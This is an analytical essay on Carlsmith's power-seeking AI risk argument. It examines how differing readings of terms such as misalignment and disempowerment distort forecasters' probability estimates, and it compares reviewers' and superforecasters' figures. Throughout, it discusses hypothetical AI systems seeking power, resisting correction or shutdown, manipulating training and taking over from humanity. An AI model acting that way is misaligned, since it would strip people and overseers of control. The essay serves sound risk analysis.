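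Carlsmith's answer depended on whether the ems are human and, if not, on how intentional the change was. He tends to count literal emulations of people as human, so if they held all the power, humanity would not have lost it. This doesn't settle Garfinkel's version, because a good imitation of a person is not a literal emulation. Carlsmith also considered a world where the ems take over through voluntary trades that benefit everyone involved, but most humans would not have wanted the result on reflection. He called this an edge case for his definition and thought something similar could matter in practice.

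Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment could be piecemeal, with one group of AI systems removing a "unit" of human agency one year and another group removing another unit the next. Carlsmith accepted that this can happen, so piecemeal disempowerment counts. But he was more optimistic that people would notice slow disempowerment and coordinate to prevent it, though they might fail. He gave most weight to two faster scenarios. In one, some AI systems gain an overwhelming advantage and take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in many different ways within about five years, without a coordinated rebellion.

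His answer helps readers estimate the probability of premise 5 as well as understand its meaning. Someone who imagines a slow loss of power should give more weight to the chance that people stop it than someone who imagines a sudden takeover.

Garfinkel's remaining case was a benign dictator, an AI system that cares about human welfare and inequality and is good in most ways but is committed to staying in charge. He wasn't sure that humanity would be disempowered if the typical person had about as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans can still direct "tons of resources" in the ways they want.

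That condition is more demanding than it sounds. The typical person today is fairly free but doesn't direct many resources. If the dictator controlled a galaxy and left people on Earth with today's freedoms, those people would have almost no resource-weighted influence over the future. They would be disempowered by Carlsmith's earlier standard, even though Garfinkel's description would still fit their lives.

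In the report, Carlsmith considers another arrangement of this kind, in which humans share power with misaligned systems they can't defeat. Humans would keep some power, but he doubts the arrangement would last, because the systems would probably have reasons to keep gaining power. A forecaster has to decide whether to count such a compromise as avoiding disempowerment or as an early stage of it.

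### Three senses of "disempowerment"

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* offers three categories for sorting these cases. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. The power has to be illegitimate because a good basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering it. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization, whether it would have exercised that influence through democracy or a human dictator.

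The cases above combine these in different ways:

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI government imprisons humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A benign AI dictator leaves people free | Yes, if its rule is illegitimate | No | Yes |
| AI systems outgrow human institutions | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | To a large extent |

A forecaster who counts disenfranchisement alone will give premise 5 a higher probability than one who also requires incapacitation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the case for expecting such empowerment to be speculative. He mostly sets aside how bad each form of disempowerment would be, which is the question in premise 6.

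### Disempowerment without power-seeking

People could also lose power without any AI system seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. A government that taxes workers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. Governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily because they depend on them less. If AI systems did most of the work, other governments could be in a similar position.

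Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income while AI systems increasingly make the decisions and control the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential.

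This drift can happen while every AI system does what its instructions require, so it needn't involve misaligned power-seeking. Premise 5 therefore excludes it. Carlsmith confirms in a footnote that even his extra percentage point or two leaves out scenarios that don't center on misaligned power-seeking.

The word "unintended" may also change meaning between premises, as gradual disempowerment shows. In premises 3 and 4, it describes behavior that a system's designers did not intend. When Carlsmith discusses premise 6, he is concerned with a loss of power that humanity did not choose. Thousands of companies might each intend their AI system to take over a market, without anyone having chosen the overall result. That loss of power would be unintended in the later sense but not in the earlier one.

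A forecaster could easily let such scenarios into premise 5, because they resemble Carlsmith's scenario of misaligned systems gaining power around the world without a rebellion. If she accepts his other credences but raises premise 5 from 40% to 50% after reading about gradual disempowerment, her total rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. This overstates the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking, because she has added catastrophes with a different cause. It probably also understates the combined risk from power-seeking and gradual disempowerment, because the increase covers only futures in which alignment is hard and misaligned systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. Gradual disempowerment requires neither condition, so it needs a separate estimate.

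The size of that estimate should depend partly on whether people would notice a slow loss of power and stop it, as Carlsmith hopes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because pressure in one part of society spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence governments and public opinion. If governments tax AI profits and support people who have lost their jobs, those people will depend on governments that no longer need them. AI-powered policing could also make protest less effective.

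Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this leave out conflict and collective resistance. He argues that people respond to how they interpret a situation, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of advanced AI could therefore disrupt society before the technology arrives, and could slow, redirect or reverse its adoption.

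This is a good reason not to assume that people would passively accept a loss of power. But Jedlička overstates the omission when he writes that the scenario includes only feedback that makes the risks worse. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep each other in check, and explain why they expect this to fail. And even if people would probably resist, they might not succeed. Jedlička's argument supports Carlsmith's view that people would notice the loss of power, but gives less support to the view that they would coordinate well enough to stop it.

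### From disempowerment to catastrophe

Carlsmith gives premise 6 a 95% probability, meaning he expects the permanent and unintentional loss of human power to be very bad for the future. He considers whether AI systems might create a good future anyway, perhaps because all highly intelligent systems come to recognize what is right, but he doubts it. If people programmed an AI system to try to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that it should try to win or reduce poverty instead. He also mentions that the systems might be conscious and happy, or partly aligned with human values.

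Thorstad lists other ways to reject premise 6. Creating happy people who would not otherwise exist might not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, or our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. But he presents these as reasons to think "a future without humanity" would not be catastrophic. That phrase describes extinction, whereas humans are still alive in most of the unclear cases above. Someone who includes all those cases when estimating premise 5 but considers only extinction for premise 6 has changed the meaning of "disempowerment".

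A weaker reading of disempowerment should usually lower the probability of premise 6, because it adds milder cases. On the weak reading, humanity loses its influence over where civilization is going, however well people live. On the strong reading, people also lose the ability to live as they want. Suppose that premises 1 to 4 are true and that the probability of disempowerment is then 0.40 on the weak reading and 0.30 on the strong one. For simplicity, assume that disempowerment is always a catastrophe on the strong reading and that the extra cases on the weak reading never are.

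| Reading used to judge premise 5 | Reading assumed for premise 6 | Product | Total with Carlsmith's first four credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.40) | Weak (0.75) | 0.30 | 4.1% |
| Strong (0.30) | Strong (1.0) | 0.30 | 4.1% |
| Strong (0.30) | Weak (0.75) | 0.225 | 3.0% |
| Weak (0.40) | Strong (1.0) | 0.40 | 5.4% |

The forecaster who gets 0.40 counted benign dictators as disempowerment in premise 5, but left them out when judging in premise 6 whether disempowerment is catastrophic. The forecaster who gets 0.225 excluded them from premise 5 but still lowered her estimate for premise 6 because of them, so she subtracted the same cases twice.

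### Carlsmith's 95% and Garfinkel's 75%

Garfinkel gave premise 6 a probability of 75%, 20 points below Carlsmith's. Part of this gap may come from different definitions of disempowerment, because the benign dictator was one of Garfinkel's reasons for doubting that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If Carlsmith is right that this case isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment, it should lower the probability of premise 5 instead.

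If a tenth of the disempowerment Garfinkel had in mind was of this kind, and none of that tenth was catastrophic, excluding it would raise his estimate for premise 6 from 75% to about 83% and lower his estimate for premise 5 from 30% to 27%. The product of the two estimates would still be 22.5%. To explain the whole gap between his 75% and Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 in this way, about a fifth of the cases he had in mind would have to be harmless ones that Carlsmith excludes. His estimate for premise 5 would then fall to about 24%, further from Carlsmith's 40%.

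Garfinkel's other reasons don't depend on the definition. He thought competition might give future digital minds much the same traits whether or not people learn to align them, so losing control would matter less. He also thought humans might never give up power deliberately, even if they should. They might enslave AI systems, keep their numbers far too low, or create systems that suffer, so losing power by accident could be better than keeping it. Carlsmith shares some of these moral concerns and thinks sharing power with AI systems may be right in the end, but he wants humanity to make that choice knowingly. They disagree about what people would do with power if they kept it, and a clearer definition would not resolve that, so the definition probably explains the smaller part of the gap.

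Carlsmith's figures could contain a similar slip, since his 95% for premise 6 fits extinction and imprisonment better than it fits the unclear cases. If a tenth of his 40% for premise 5 came from harmless cases, and the 95% applied only to the rest, his total would be 4.6% instead of 5.1%.

This explains little of the difference between Garfinkel's and Carlsmith's totals. Replacing Garfinkel's 75% with 95% raises his total only from 0.4% to 0.5%, about a tenth of Carlsmith's.

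## Comparing and combining numbers from people who read the terms differently

Two people can each use their terms consistently across premises but still mean different things by them. In the flood example, a forecaster who uses the weak reading gives 0.6 and 1/3, and one who uses the strong reading gives 0.3 and 2/3. Both get 0.2, and they disagree about the premises only because they define the terms differently.

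A consistent difference in reading can therefore explain why two people have different totals only if the strong reading leaves out some floods. If it doesn't, they disagree about the world, or at least one of them has made a mistake.

### Averages and medians

Suppose someone combines these two forecasts by averaging each premise separately. The averages are 0.45 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.225, although both forecasters said 0.2. Multiplying out the averages shows where the extra comes from:

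(0.6 + 0.3)/2 × (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.225

The two 0.2s are the forecasters' own answers. The 0.4 and the 0.1 each multiply one person's first factor by the other's second, so they are the same inconsistent products that a single forecaster gets by switching definitions between premises. In general, these two products are P(B)/r and r × P(B). Their average is never below P(B), so when everyone agrees on the total, averaging premise by premise can overstate it but not understate it.

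Medians can distort the result more. In this example, three forecasters each give a total of 0.1:

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Forecaster B | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forecaster C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.635 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.1 |

All three forecasters could have identical beliefs. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Premise 1 is true in 80 of them on its weak reading and in 40 on its strong reading. Premises 1 and 2 are both true in 40 on their weak readings and in 20 on their strong readings, and 10 of those 20 end in catastrophe. A uses the weak reading of both premises, B uses the weak reading of premise 1 and the strong reading of premise 2, and C uses the strong reading of both. None of them slips between readings, but multiplying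 the medians gives twice the right answer, because each forecaster has one unusually low number, each on a different premise, and the medians discard all three.

Multiplying the median for each premise can also make the result too low. If three people give (0.8, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.8, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.8), each person's numbers multiply to 5%, but the medians multiply to 1.6%.

### Geometric means

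The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people give a₁, a₂ and a₃ for one premise and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the next, then:

∛(a₁a₂a₃) × ∛(b₁b₂b₃) = ∛(a₁b₁ × a₂b₂ × a₃b₃)

The left side combines people's numbers for each premise and then multiplies the results, while the right side combines everyone's totals. The two sides are equal because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and this holds for any number of people and premises. If everyone has the same total, multiplying the geometric means for the premises gives that total.

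Geometric means don't correct a forecaster's slip. The pooled 0.635 for premise 1 isn't the probability of any one claim, because it mixes two readings. It also depends on whether the question asks for the probability that the premise is true or that it is false. The same three people give 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to premise 1 being false, and the geometric mean of those numbers is 0.288, so the pooled probabilities of true and false add up to 0.92 instead of 1. A very low answer also has a large effect, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Anyone who needs only the total can take the median of the forecasters' totals, which is also 0.1 here.

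### The reviewers' probabilities

Carlsmith published the completed reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. These are the figures from the reviewers other than Garfinkel and Soares. The anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
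| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
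| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Computer scientist | >99% | 50% | None | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |

Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise in their forms, if we include Garfinkel. Their median answers for the six premises are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. The median of their nine totals is 3.5%, which is Tarsney's figure. Adding Soares's quick six-premise estimates raises the product of the medians to 12.8% and the median total to 6.3%. In both cases, the product of the medians is at least twice the median total.

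The gap has the same cause as in the three-forecaster example. Low totals mostly come from low numbers on different premises, such as Garfinkel's 15% for premise 3, the engineer's 10% for premise 4 and Aschenbrenner's 20% for premise 5. But real disagreement about which premises are unlikely to hold would produce a gap even if everyone read the terms identically, so the gap is no evidence that they read them differently.

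Combining the nine reviewers' estimates with geometric means lowers the total to 1.2%. Without Thorstad, whose total is more than 10,000 times smaller than any of the other eight, it would be 4.7%. A demanding reading of premise 3 can't be the main reason his total is so low, because replacing his 0.1% for that premise with 100% would raise it to only about 0.02%.

Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, well below his stated 65%. He explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised by his own figure of 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. A term changing meaning between premises could produce a gap like this, but so could failing to fully assume the earlier premises when estimating a later one.

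Aschenbrenner's and the engineer's estimates nearly fit the pattern of a verbal dispute. Aschenbrenner gives 65% to premise 4 and 20% to premise 5, while the engineer gives 10% and 90%, so the products are 13% and 9%. Perhaps the engineer counted only failures that would be very hard to stop, which would make premise 4 less likely and premise 5 more likely. But the engineer was also optimistic that warning shots would prevent high-impact failures, whereas Aschenbrenner expected people to stop the systems after they had done serious damage. This real disagreement about timing would produce the same numbers.

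### Aschenbrenner's subtle misalignment

Aschenbrenner was the clearest about reading the terms differently. On his form for Open Philanthropy, he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 but said that the "vast majority" of it was subtle misalignment. Carlsmith didn't think subtle misalignment was one of the main kinds to consider, so the two gave the same figure but disagreed about what kind of misalignment it mainly covered.

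Aschenbrenner put premise 5 at 20% and said he was "mostly counting only disempowerment that is catastrophic". He put premise 6 at 50%, adding that he would have gone lower if he had included subtler disempowerment in premise 5.

That remark suggests he was trying to keep premises 5 and 6 consistent. He had two reasons for doubting that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. One was that people would probably let an AI system take over only if it was subtly misaligned, such as one that maximized GDP and neglected opera. The other was that AI systems might have better values than humans, for which he took "a 50% haircut". His answer of 50% matches the second reason alone, as it should if he had already excluded the subtle cases from premise 5. But if by "catastrophic" he had meant an existential catastrophe, premise 6 would be true by definition, and his total should be about 1% instead of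 0.5%.

The step from premise 3 to premise 5 is more doubtful. Suppose "vast majority" means 80%, and that the disempowerment he counted requires severe misalignment. Then of 100 futures in which premises 1 to 3 hold, only 20 involve severe misalignment. His figures for premises 4 and 5 imply that 13 of the 100 end in catastrophic disempowerment, so severely misaligned systems would win about two-thirds of the time. Yet he argued that people would probably stop such systems. If "vast majority" means 90%, his figures are impossible, because only 10 of the 100 futures would involve severe misalignment, fewer than the 13 that end in disempowerment.

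He may therefore have pictured severe misalignment more often in premise 5 than his answer to premise 3 allows, which would make his total too high. The evidence is not strong, because he said "mostly" and put a question mark after his 20%.

Carlsmith's reply was largely about the world rather than definitions. He doubted that subtly misaligned systems would often lead to fairly good futures, because he thinks that slightly wrong values, pursued to an extreme, usually lead to bad outcomes. In effect, he expects r to be high for this pair of readings. A slip between them would hardly matter if Carlsmith is right, but could matter a lot if Aschenbrenner is.

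Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also seem to have pictured different kinds of disempowerment. Aschenbrenner argued that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, as countries and companies do. Carlsmith answered that no single human rules the world either, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a whole. Several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website, might hold each other in check while humans could no longer compete with any of them. Premise 5 includes this case, so showing that no single system will take over is not enough to show that the premise is unlikely. Carlsmith thought much of their disagreement was about whether humans without aligned APS systems could stay competitive by other means, such as narrower AI tools and control over computing resources.

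### Other reviewers on the terms

Few of the other reviewers seem to have made definitions a main objection. Carlsmith's summaries of their objections mention definitional complaints for only three of the ten reviewers in the table, and all three concern APS systems. Lifland wanted a clearer definition of strategic awareness. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much a system must understand to be strategically aware. The computer scientist was hesitant about the definition of APS systems as a whole. But the summaries may understate how often the problem arose, because the summary of Aschenbrenner's review omits his remarks about readings.

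Aschenbrenner also found the difference between planning and strategic awareness "a bit fuzzy". He thought strategic awareness involved long-range planning, which he considered much harder to achieve than human-level language ability. This helps to explain his 25% estimate for the timelines premise.

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel discussed the meaning of "planning" in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Garfinkel's example was AlphaGo without the search procedure that simulates how a game might continue. Kokotajlo argued that a big enough network with enough training would run something like these simulations internally. Garfinkel accepted that a network with a huge number of layers could conceivably do this on a loose reading of "planning", but not on a strict one. Carlsmith said his own concept was closest to the loose reading. Garfinkel suspected that different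 ideas of planning were an underappreciated source of disagreement about AI risk.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for reviews by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment recruited 21 of them, 10 with expertise in AI and 11 without. They completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with an added question about whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the overall probability they would have estimated directly.

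The forecasters first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could make final changes in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
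| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the first round, the product of the premise medians was about three times the median overall estimate, but by May 2023 it was about a fifth of that estimate. The premise medians are therefore a poor guide to what the group believed about the total, and their product can be too high or too low.

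Some forecasters' overall estimates also conflict with the probabilities they gave for individual premises. One gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, although their probabilities for the first four premises multiply to 2.4%. These numbers make more sense if the forecaster was giving the probability that each event would happen at all, without assuming the earlier premises were true. Another forecaster estimated 15% overall, although their probabilities for the first five premises multiply to about 4%.

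In the first round, nine forecasters gave premise 6 a probability of 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four fell in between. Some of those with low answers may have ignored the condition, as the forecaster with 5% overall seems to have done. Others may have had milder kinds of disempowerment in mind, or thought that losing power would not be so bad. Carlsmith considered this premise largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. The final median of 40% lies between the high and low groups, so it may not represent a view that many people held.

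One AI expert gave two forecasts for each question, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged each pair because the double entries were distorting the medians. The averaged premise probabilities multiply to about 0.005%, while the averaged overall estimate is 0.1%. Averaging removed the exercise's most direct evidence of how much a definition can matter.

### How much a difference in reading could explain

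Nobody systematically recorded which reading each person used, so the numbers can't show who changed definitions between premises. They can still limit how much of a disagreement could come from reading the terms differently. Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities to the first three premises and lower ones to the last three. This pattern would appear if the superforecasters consistently used a weaker definition of misalignment, or of APS systems.

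But a difference in reading can't explain most of the disagreement about the later premises. The superforecasters' May 2023 medians for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If a difference in reading were the only cause, their medians for the last three should multiply to half of his 25%, or about 12%, but they multiply to 0.5%. Dividing the group's overall estimate of 1% by 42% avoids multiplying the last three medians, but still gives only about 2.4%.

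The exercise also suggests a rough value of r for one pair of concepts. When asked separately about AGI, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 40% that it would exist by 2070, half their 80% for APS systems. Carlsmith pointed out that the two thresholds differ, but he wasn't sure this justified such a large gap. If every AGI would also be an APS system, these medians imply an r of 0.5, the same as in the flood example.

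## The report's general defense and ways to keep definitions fixed

Early in the report, Carlsmith writes that he would like to be more precise about various concepts he uses, and warns that the imprecision might mislead readers. Just before giving his credences, he adds that he hasn't worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where someone has to decide who won each bet. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

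He gives numbers anyway because he thinks phrases such as "significant risk" are worse. He encourages others to write more precise premises, but warns that overly precise ones can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". In a footnote, he adds that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind, but one person forming a view can stick to one interpretation. He also says there that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 seems to him less ambiguous than the premises.

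### How far the defense goes

Carlsmith is right that numbers are better than vague words. If he and Soares had both called alignment difficulty "a serious possibility", nobody would have asked why one meant 35% and the other 95%. But a forecaster can also add a sentence explaining what the number is the probability of.

Treating the numbers as rough protects readers from moderate errors. If a single slip has inflated Carlsmith's 5.1%, the consistent answer is still within his usual range of about 1% to 10% as long as r is at least about 0.2. But three slips that all inflate the total, each with r = 0.5, would put the consistent answer at about 0.6%, below the range. Treating the numbers as rough also doesn't tell readers which way to adjust them.

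The warning about slimming down scenarios applies only to narrow definitions, and a precise definition can be broad. For example, a forecaster could define "power-seeking" as any of 20 listed behaviors. If a precise definition does exclude something, she can add it back, as with the floods caused by melting snow. A definition that shifts between premises is harder to fix. A slightly narrow definition is therefore usually safer than an unclear one, provided she remembers to add what it leaves out.

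The footnote's first reassurance is about confusion between people. One person can stick to a single interpretation but may not, and the report's wording makes consistency harder. The abstract describes premise 3 as a comparison between "aligned" and "misaligned" systems and mentions power-seeking only in premise 4. In the full version, premise 3 already requires power-seeking. Suppose a reader judges premise 3 from the abstract, gives it 60% because many kinds of misalignment would count, and then accepts Carlsmith's other credences. Her total is 7.7%, but his 65% for premise 4 assumes the full version of premise 3, which she hasn't estimated.

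The second reassurance is partly right, because a single claim has no separate factors between which a term's meaning could change. But "disempowerment" still has unclear cases, such as the benign dictator.

The footnote also describes a different event from the one the product measures. Carlsmith's first five credences give 5.4% for disempowerment that happens in the way the premises describe. Disempowerment from any cause must be at least as likely, since it also includes gradual disempowerment without power-seeking. Someone who answers 8% to the broader question doesn't necessarily disagree with him.

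### The three-premise version as a check

The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix (65%, 35% and 20%) seems to be a test of his consistency. It omits the trillion-dollar step, so readers can't picture one kind of damage in premise 4 of the longer version and another in premise 5. It still includes the step from alignment difficulty to what misaligned systems do.

Both versions start with the same 65%, so the comparison depends on the remaining premises:

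Three-premise version: 0.35 × 0.20 = 7.0%

Six-premise version: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

These totals are close, but Carlsmith writes that he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not an independent check. If a shift in definitions had distorted the six-premise total, adjusting the short version to match would have copied the distortion.

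Even an independent check of this kind would miss a moderate slip. Of the 35 percentage points he gives to alignment difficulty in the short version, 32 come from cases with strong incentives (80% × 40%). His later credences imply a 24.7% chance of catastrophe in those cases. The last premise of the short version should therefore have a probability of at least 22.6% (0.32 × 0.247 / 0.35), even if the cases behind the other three points never lead to catastrophe.

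Rounded to the nearest 5%, that would be 25%, but Carlsmith gave 20%. Using 25% instead of 20% raises the short version's total from 4.6% to 5.7%. A slip with r = 0.8 would change the total by the same factor, so nobody could tell it from rounding.

### Carlsmith's later definitions

Carlsmith's later work keeps some of the 2021 definitions and replaces others. In his March 2022 talk, he defined misaligned behavior and practical PS-alignment as before, even though he had raised his overall probability. Thorstad quotes the same definition of misaligned behavior from the shorter version of the report and takes the six premises from it, but states each premise as an unconditional claim. That suits a paper about whether the claims are true, but a reader who wanted to multiply the premises' probabilities would have to restore the conditions.

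Carlsmith uses different terms in his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He says there that an AI system has "gone rogue" when it engages in certain power-seeking behaviors that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown, manipulating training, or seeking unauthorized resources.

This definition no longer requires the behavior to come from a problem with the system's objectives. That would make the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 easier to classify, because nobody would have to decide whether a false belief or a bad objective caused a break-in. But the definition is narrower in another respect, because a system that seizes power on a user's instructions hasn't gone rogue, even if its designers never intended this. A credence for the 2021 term therefore can't simply be reused for the new one.

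The new definition doesn't set a minimum severity either. Carlsmith's list includes both ignoring instructions and harming people to gain power. He uses a separate term, "loss of control", for the severe outcome, a future in which rogue systems have become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. He excludes voluntary transfers of power, which settles some unclear cases of disempowerment.

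His earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, used the phrase "a bad form of AI takeover" instead. In the essay, he says he likes the word "takeover" less because it suggests a single coordinated effort. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a system counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to help bring about a takeover. Premise 5 has no such requirement, so a forecaster who applied this test to it would set its probability too low.

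The 2025 essay also defines "solving" alignment. People have solved it if they have avoided a loss of control, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, built superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main benefits safely. They could be safe without solving it, for instance by never building such agents, and they could still be in danger after solving it, because a rogue system might already be loose elsewhere. So the probability that nobody solves alignment can't replace premise 3 or the probability of catastrophe.

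Carlsmith gives stricter standards their own names, such as "permanent safety" for a world forever secure from loss of control. Explicit wording also makes misunderstandings easy to correct. When a reader asked whether losing the benefits through misuse would mean that alignment was unsolved, Carlsmith answered that his definition requires only access to the benefits.

### Some incentive and enough incentive

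In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith writes that people often leave instrumental convergence "too amorphous", and admits that he did so himself in some of his previous work. This bears directly on premises 3 and 4. An argument that a system will seek power has to show that doing so is its best option overall, not just that it has some incentive to. That depends on its other motives, its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its alternatives are.

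His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under another name. To put invented numbers on her choice, suppose she values her current life at 10, life abroad with the money at 16, and getting caught at −10, and that her dislike of lying and stealing takes 5 off the value of success. Stealing is then worth:

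0.5 × (16 − 5) + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.5

The money gives her some incentive, but keeping her job is much better. If success were certain, stealing would be worth 11, and she would do it.

"Has an incentive to seek power" can therefore mean that power would be useful to a system or, more strongly, that the system finds seeking power worth the risk. A forecaster could raise her credence in premise 3 because power would be useful to almost any system, and then assume the stronger meaning in premise 4. This is inconsistent with Carlsmith's definition of practical PS-misalignment, which requires the system to actually seek power. But a forecaster who relies on the argument from usefulness can make this mistake even if she has read his definition, because the argument supports only the weaker meaning.

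The size of the error depends on which systems she has in mind. Carlsmith argues that if a system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, even a slight advantage from taking over could be enough reason to try. It would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a method that its other motives allowed. So r is close to 1 for such a system, but could be much lower for the weaker systems that also count as APS systems.

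### Writing down the reading first

The simplest remedy is to write down what each premise means before assigning it a probability, because someone who already has a number in mind may choose the definition that fits it.

Decision analysts use a "clarity test" to judge whether a description is clear enough. They imagine a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but won't make judgment calls. A claim passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it comes true without asking what any of the words mean. "There will be heavy rain next month" fails, but it would pass if it defined heavy rain as more than 50 mm recorded by the town's rain gauge between one midnight and the next.

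Premise 4 comes fairly close to passing. The clairvoyant would still have to ask whether slower economic growth counts as damage, and how to divide the blame for a crash that a power-seeking system and a careless bank both contributed to. Premise 3 is further from passing. It compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, and people may never try to build one of them. The clairvoyant sees everything that will happen, but not how hard an untried project would have been. A forecaster could replace "much harder" with "at least twice as expensive", but she would still have to judge what the untried project would have cost.

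Regan, Colyvan and Burgman's 2002 taxonomy of uncertainty, written for ecologists, helps show why one fix won't work for every term. A vague term has borderline cases, an ambiguous one has several meanings, and an underspecific one is too general for its purpose. "Much harder" is vague, so a threshold helps. "Planning" turned out to be ambiguous when Garfinkel and Carlsmith discussed it, and a threshold would not have settled which meaning to use. "Damage" is underspecific until someone says what kinds of loss it includes.

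This remedy takes time, and a very exact definition may exclude scenarios the forecaster cares about. The remedy also doesn't stop her from relying on evidence for a different reading of the claim. She can reduce that risk by listing her main reasons beside each number and checking that each one supports the claim as written. For example, the experiment with keys and chests wouldn't belong beside a claim about systems that resist human control.

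### Making each outcome the next condition

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents face a similar problem when one stage of an analysis feeds into the next. The first stage estimates how often equipment failures and human errors would damage a reactor's core. The second estimates the chance that radioactive material would then escape. That chance depends on how the core was damaged, so "core damage" alone is too broad a condition.

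The engineers therefore sort accidents into "plant damage states", according to features that affect what happens next, such as the pressure in the reactor and whether the cooling systems for the containment building still work. The second stage starts separately from each state. If the states cover every case without overlapping, the total is:

P(release) = the sum, over all states, of P(state) × P(release | state)

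The same method could connect premises 4 and 5. One invented way to arrive at Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, given premises 1 to 3, is to divide the failures by whether the systems resist when people try to stop them:

| State after $1 trillion of damage | Probability | Chance of disempowerment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems don't resist correction | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| The systems resist correction | 20% | 85% | 17% |
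| Total | 65% | 40% (weighted average) | 26% |

A forecaster who estimated the 65% with both states in mind, but imagined only systems that resist when judging premise 5, would multiply 65% by 85% and get 55%. If she imagined only systems that don't resist, she would get 13%. The table prevents both mistakes, because each probability of disempowerment applies to a stated kind of failure.

This approach requires more estimates, some of them about situations nobody has seen. The forecaster has to choose features that matter for the next premise. Dividing failures into those above and below $2 trillion would be just as precise but much less useful. She also needs a state for failures that don't fit the others.

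### Asking about both readings

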